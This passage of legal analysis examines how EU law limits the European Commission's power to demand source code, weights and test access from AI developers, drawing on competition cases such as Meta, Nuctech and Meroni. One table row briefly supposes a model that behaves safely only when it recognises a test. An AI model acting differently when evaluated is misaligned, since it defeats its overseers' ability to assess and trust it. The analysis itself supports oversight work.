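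Legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyer and client confidential, applies from the start of an investigation. The Court recognised it in 1982, but only for advice that relates to the client's rights of defence and comes from an independent lawyer qualified in Europe. In 2010 it confirmed that privilege does not cover a company's in-house lawyers. A memo on the filter by an American developer's general counsel could therefore be privileged in a US court but available to the Commission. The code and weights are not legal advice, and sending a copy to a lawyer would not make them privileged.

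### Trade secrets and proportionality

A developer can't refuse access just because its code is a trade secret. Article 78 of the AI Act places the duty of confidentiality mainly on whoever receives the information. Authorities must protect trade secrets, including source code. They must request only strictly necessary data, secure it, and delete it when they no longer need it. The European Commission's implementing regulation applies the same duties to outside experts. The Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before the appointment and can end the appointment if those arrangements prove inadequate.

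These duties offer limited protection once a leak has happened. If a competitor obtained a copy of the weights, a court could award damages but could not take back what the competitor had learned. Developers will therefore probably focus on proportionality. A measure is proportionate if it suits its purpose, goes no further than necessary and does not impose a burden that is excessive relative to the benefit.

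An EU court can uphold a very broad demand for documents. In 2020 the Commission ordered Meta to hand over documents from three managers that contained certain phrases, including "big question" and "for free", or face a possible fine of €8 million a day (The Irish Times, *Meta loses court battle with European Commission*, 2023). Meta argued that the search would catch irrelevant and private material. The General Court found that Meta had not shown that the request went further than necessary, or that a virtual data room gave sensitive personal data too little protection (Court of Justice of the EU, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20*, 2023). In February 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing Meta's appeals.

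The Commission must give more precise reasons for requesting information as it learns more about a case. In a group of 2016 cases, the Court of Justice considered the reasons given for information requests that the Commission had sent two years after its first inspections. The Court held that the Commission could have described its suspicions in more detail by then, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Limits on EU information requests in competition investigations* (2016). The AI Office would be open to the same criticism if it had already read a developer's replies and still asked for "all source code".

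The table suggests how proportionality might apply to different questions about a model. No court has yet ruled on such a demand.

| What the Commission wants to know | Access that is probably enough | Demand that is easier to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse to help with cyberattacks? | Queries through an interface | The weights |
| Is the filter off for some customers? | The filter's code, settings and logs | The code for training the model |
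| Would the model help if it did not recognise the test? | Computing with the weights on the developer's machines | A copy of the weights on an expert's own servers |

A copy might still be justified if the developer had tampered with an earlier test. Otherwise, a copy adds a large risk of theft and little evidence.

### How much discretion an agency or expert can have

EU law also limits who can make the decision. *Meroni* (1958) concerned two private bodies that ran a scrap-metal scheme for the Commission's predecessor. The Court of Justice held that an institution can delegate clearly defined executive powers that it can supervise, but not wide discretion to make policy. EU lawyers still call this the Meroni doctrine.

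The Court relaxed it in 2014, when it ruled on the United Kingdom's challenge to an EU agency's emergency power to restrict short selling, a way to bet that a share price will fall. The Court upheld the power because the legislation closely limited it. The agency could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability with cross-border effects, and only if national regulators had not dealt with the threat adequately. It also had to consult other bodies, and its measures were temporary.

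A separate EU agency for AI could therefore have real powers, but a law that let it ban any model it considered too dangerous would be vulnerable to legal challenge. The AI Office avoids much of this problem because it is part of the European Commission rather than a separate agency. The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* placed it within one of the Commission's departments, and it relies on powers that the AI Act gives to the Commission. But the Commission is a political body, so a developer or a foreign government can more easily suspect that trade policy influenced a safety decision.

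Outside experts who run a test and report the score are doing technical work, but deciding that a risk is unacceptable is a judgement that belongs to the Commission. Simoncini (2025) describes a similar dispute over the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks. Shareholders and creditors argued that the board had very broad powers and that the Commission was "simply rubber-stamping" its decision. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that the Commission's endorsement made such a decision binding. The Commission would be wise to set each expert's questions in advance and give its own reasons for accepting the answers.

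I-CONnect's *Delegated powers, political choices* explains that the EU legislature can't delegate essential political choices to the Commission, which also limits the Commission's rule-making. A developer might use that argument against a Commission rule that fixed an acceptable probability of catastrophe. CCIA Europe raised a related objection to the draft implementing regulation, arguing that the law allowed interim measures only against AI systems, not models, and that the draft gave developers no right to be heard first. The final version kept the power to impose interim measures and still doesn't mention a prior hearing, which EU law would normally require unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

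### When the evidence is in another country

Most frontier developers keep their models and research staff outside the EU. The closest precedent for inspectors seeking data held abroad concerns Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024 the Commission inspected its Dutch and Polish subsidiaries under the EU's law on foreign subsidies and asked for employees' mailboxes. The subsidiaries replied that the mailboxes were on servers in China and that handing them over could break Chinese law.

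Nuctech's subsidiaries asked the General Court to suspend the Commission's demands while it considered the case. In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the court's president refused, reasoning that the Commission must be able to request information from companies outside the EU if their conduct could substantially affect the EU market. Otherwise, companies could defeat an investigation by storing data abroad. The validity of the demands depended on EU law, not Chinese law. The subsidiaries also had not explained why they could not open the mailboxes or shown that they had asked China for permission.

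This ruling was only preliminary. At a hearing in April 2026, Nuctech argued that the demands interfered with its freedom to organise its IT systems (Crofts, 2026, *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands*). The court had not decided the main case by mid-June, when Simmons & Simmons suggested in *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) that the outcome could also affect investigations under AI law.

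The Commission's position is stronger under the AI Act in one respect, because it can address a demand to the American or Chinese developer itself and doesn't have to show that a European subsidiary can reach the data. Its position is weaker for a model that the developer has never offered in Europe, because the effect on the EU market is harder to prove and the Act's research exemption is in dispute.

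A favourable EU judgment doesn't bind a foreign government. In May 2026 China ordered everyone under its jurisdiction not to comply with the Commission's cross-border measures against Nuctech. China issued a similar order in August over an investigation of the retailer JD.com, according to Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026).

Chinese export law could also prevent a developer from complying with a demand for source code. In November 2026, Yicai reported on a Chinese AI company that had promised an American rival it would send its code to an outside reviewer. China then restricted exports of the technology and refused the company a licence. The company offered to let reviewers inspect the code in China, but a New York arbitrator rejected the offer and awarded the rival $70 million. In October 2026, a Chinese court refused to enforce the award.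 A Chinese developer could also offer the Commission an inspection in China, and the Commission should take the offer seriously if officials could choose the tests and verify that the code was genuine.

### Whether Washington could block a European test

Conner's question about whether the unpublished US testing framework restricts sharing models with foreign governments also matters to the EU. The framework is voluntary, so it could not by itself make such sharing illegal, but it could discourage a developer that had promised to consult US officials first and wanted to keep their goodwill.

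An export control order would be a more serious obstacle. Read literally, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic would have shut out the Commission's staff and most of its experts. Remote testing on the developer's machines would reduce the conflict, because export law covers it less clearly than a transfer of weights. It would also reduce the risk of theft, but it would not have complied with the letter as written.

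The reasoning in *Nuctech* suggests that a US prohibition would not automatically excuse a refusal. A developer would have a better defence, at least against a large fine, if it had applied promptly for a US licence and proposed another way to run the test.

### What the Commission can enforce from Brussels

Article 54 of the AI Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they offer a general-purpose model there. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The representative must keep the technical documentation for ten years, give it to the AI Office on request and cooperate with officials. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaching its duties, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

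That last duty could provide a useful warning. But the representative may be a small firm with no access to the weights or test logs, and the fines for breaking the model rules fall on the developer. The Commission can enforce a fine against assets in Europe through national courts. American courts generally don't collect foreign governments' fines, so a developer with no European assets might not pay.

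Access to the market is often the stronger threat. Consider a developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, which could be fined up to €600 million:

- If 20% of its turnover comes from the EU, leaving would cost it €4 billion a year in sales, so it would probably rather pay the fine and comply.
- If only 2% comes from the EU, leaving would cost €400 million a year, and it might well withdraw instead of handing over its most valuable secret.

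Withdrawal protects European customers from a product but does not give the Commission the evidence. It is even less effective for a model whose weights are already public, because people can keep using their copies.

### Whether the limits bind in practice

The best argument that these legal limits hinder AI audits is the delay they can cause. Hoechst delayed a search by 72 days, and a developer's routine clean-up could delete its test logs sooner. Meta was still contesting a 2020 request in 2026, by which time an AI company would have replaced its models several times. The AI Office's small staff would also have to write decisions that survive this kind of litigation, which competition officials have practised for decades. Competition officials can also inspect offices and impose daily penalties at known rates, and the AI Act does not clearly provide either power for models.

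A court challenge does not normally suspend the European Commission's demand, and judges refused to suspend the measures against Hoechst and Nuctech. The Commission lost to Deutsche Bahn because it searched beyond the stated subject of the inspection, and to Michelin because its evidence was weak. It can avoid both problems with more careful preparation. The Commission has investigated cartels under these rules for decades, and most large companies cooperate because they want to keep selling in Europe.

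That record is good evidence that rights of defence won't stop the Commission from testing a model on sale in the EU, but much weaker evidence about research models in California, because cartels usually leave some documents in European offices. Competition authorities have partly dealt with the problem of evidence held abroad through cooperation agreements, including one between the EU and the United States from 1991. A similar agreement on AI could let American officials run the Commission's tests in the United States and share the results, if the two sides trusted each other enough to sign it.
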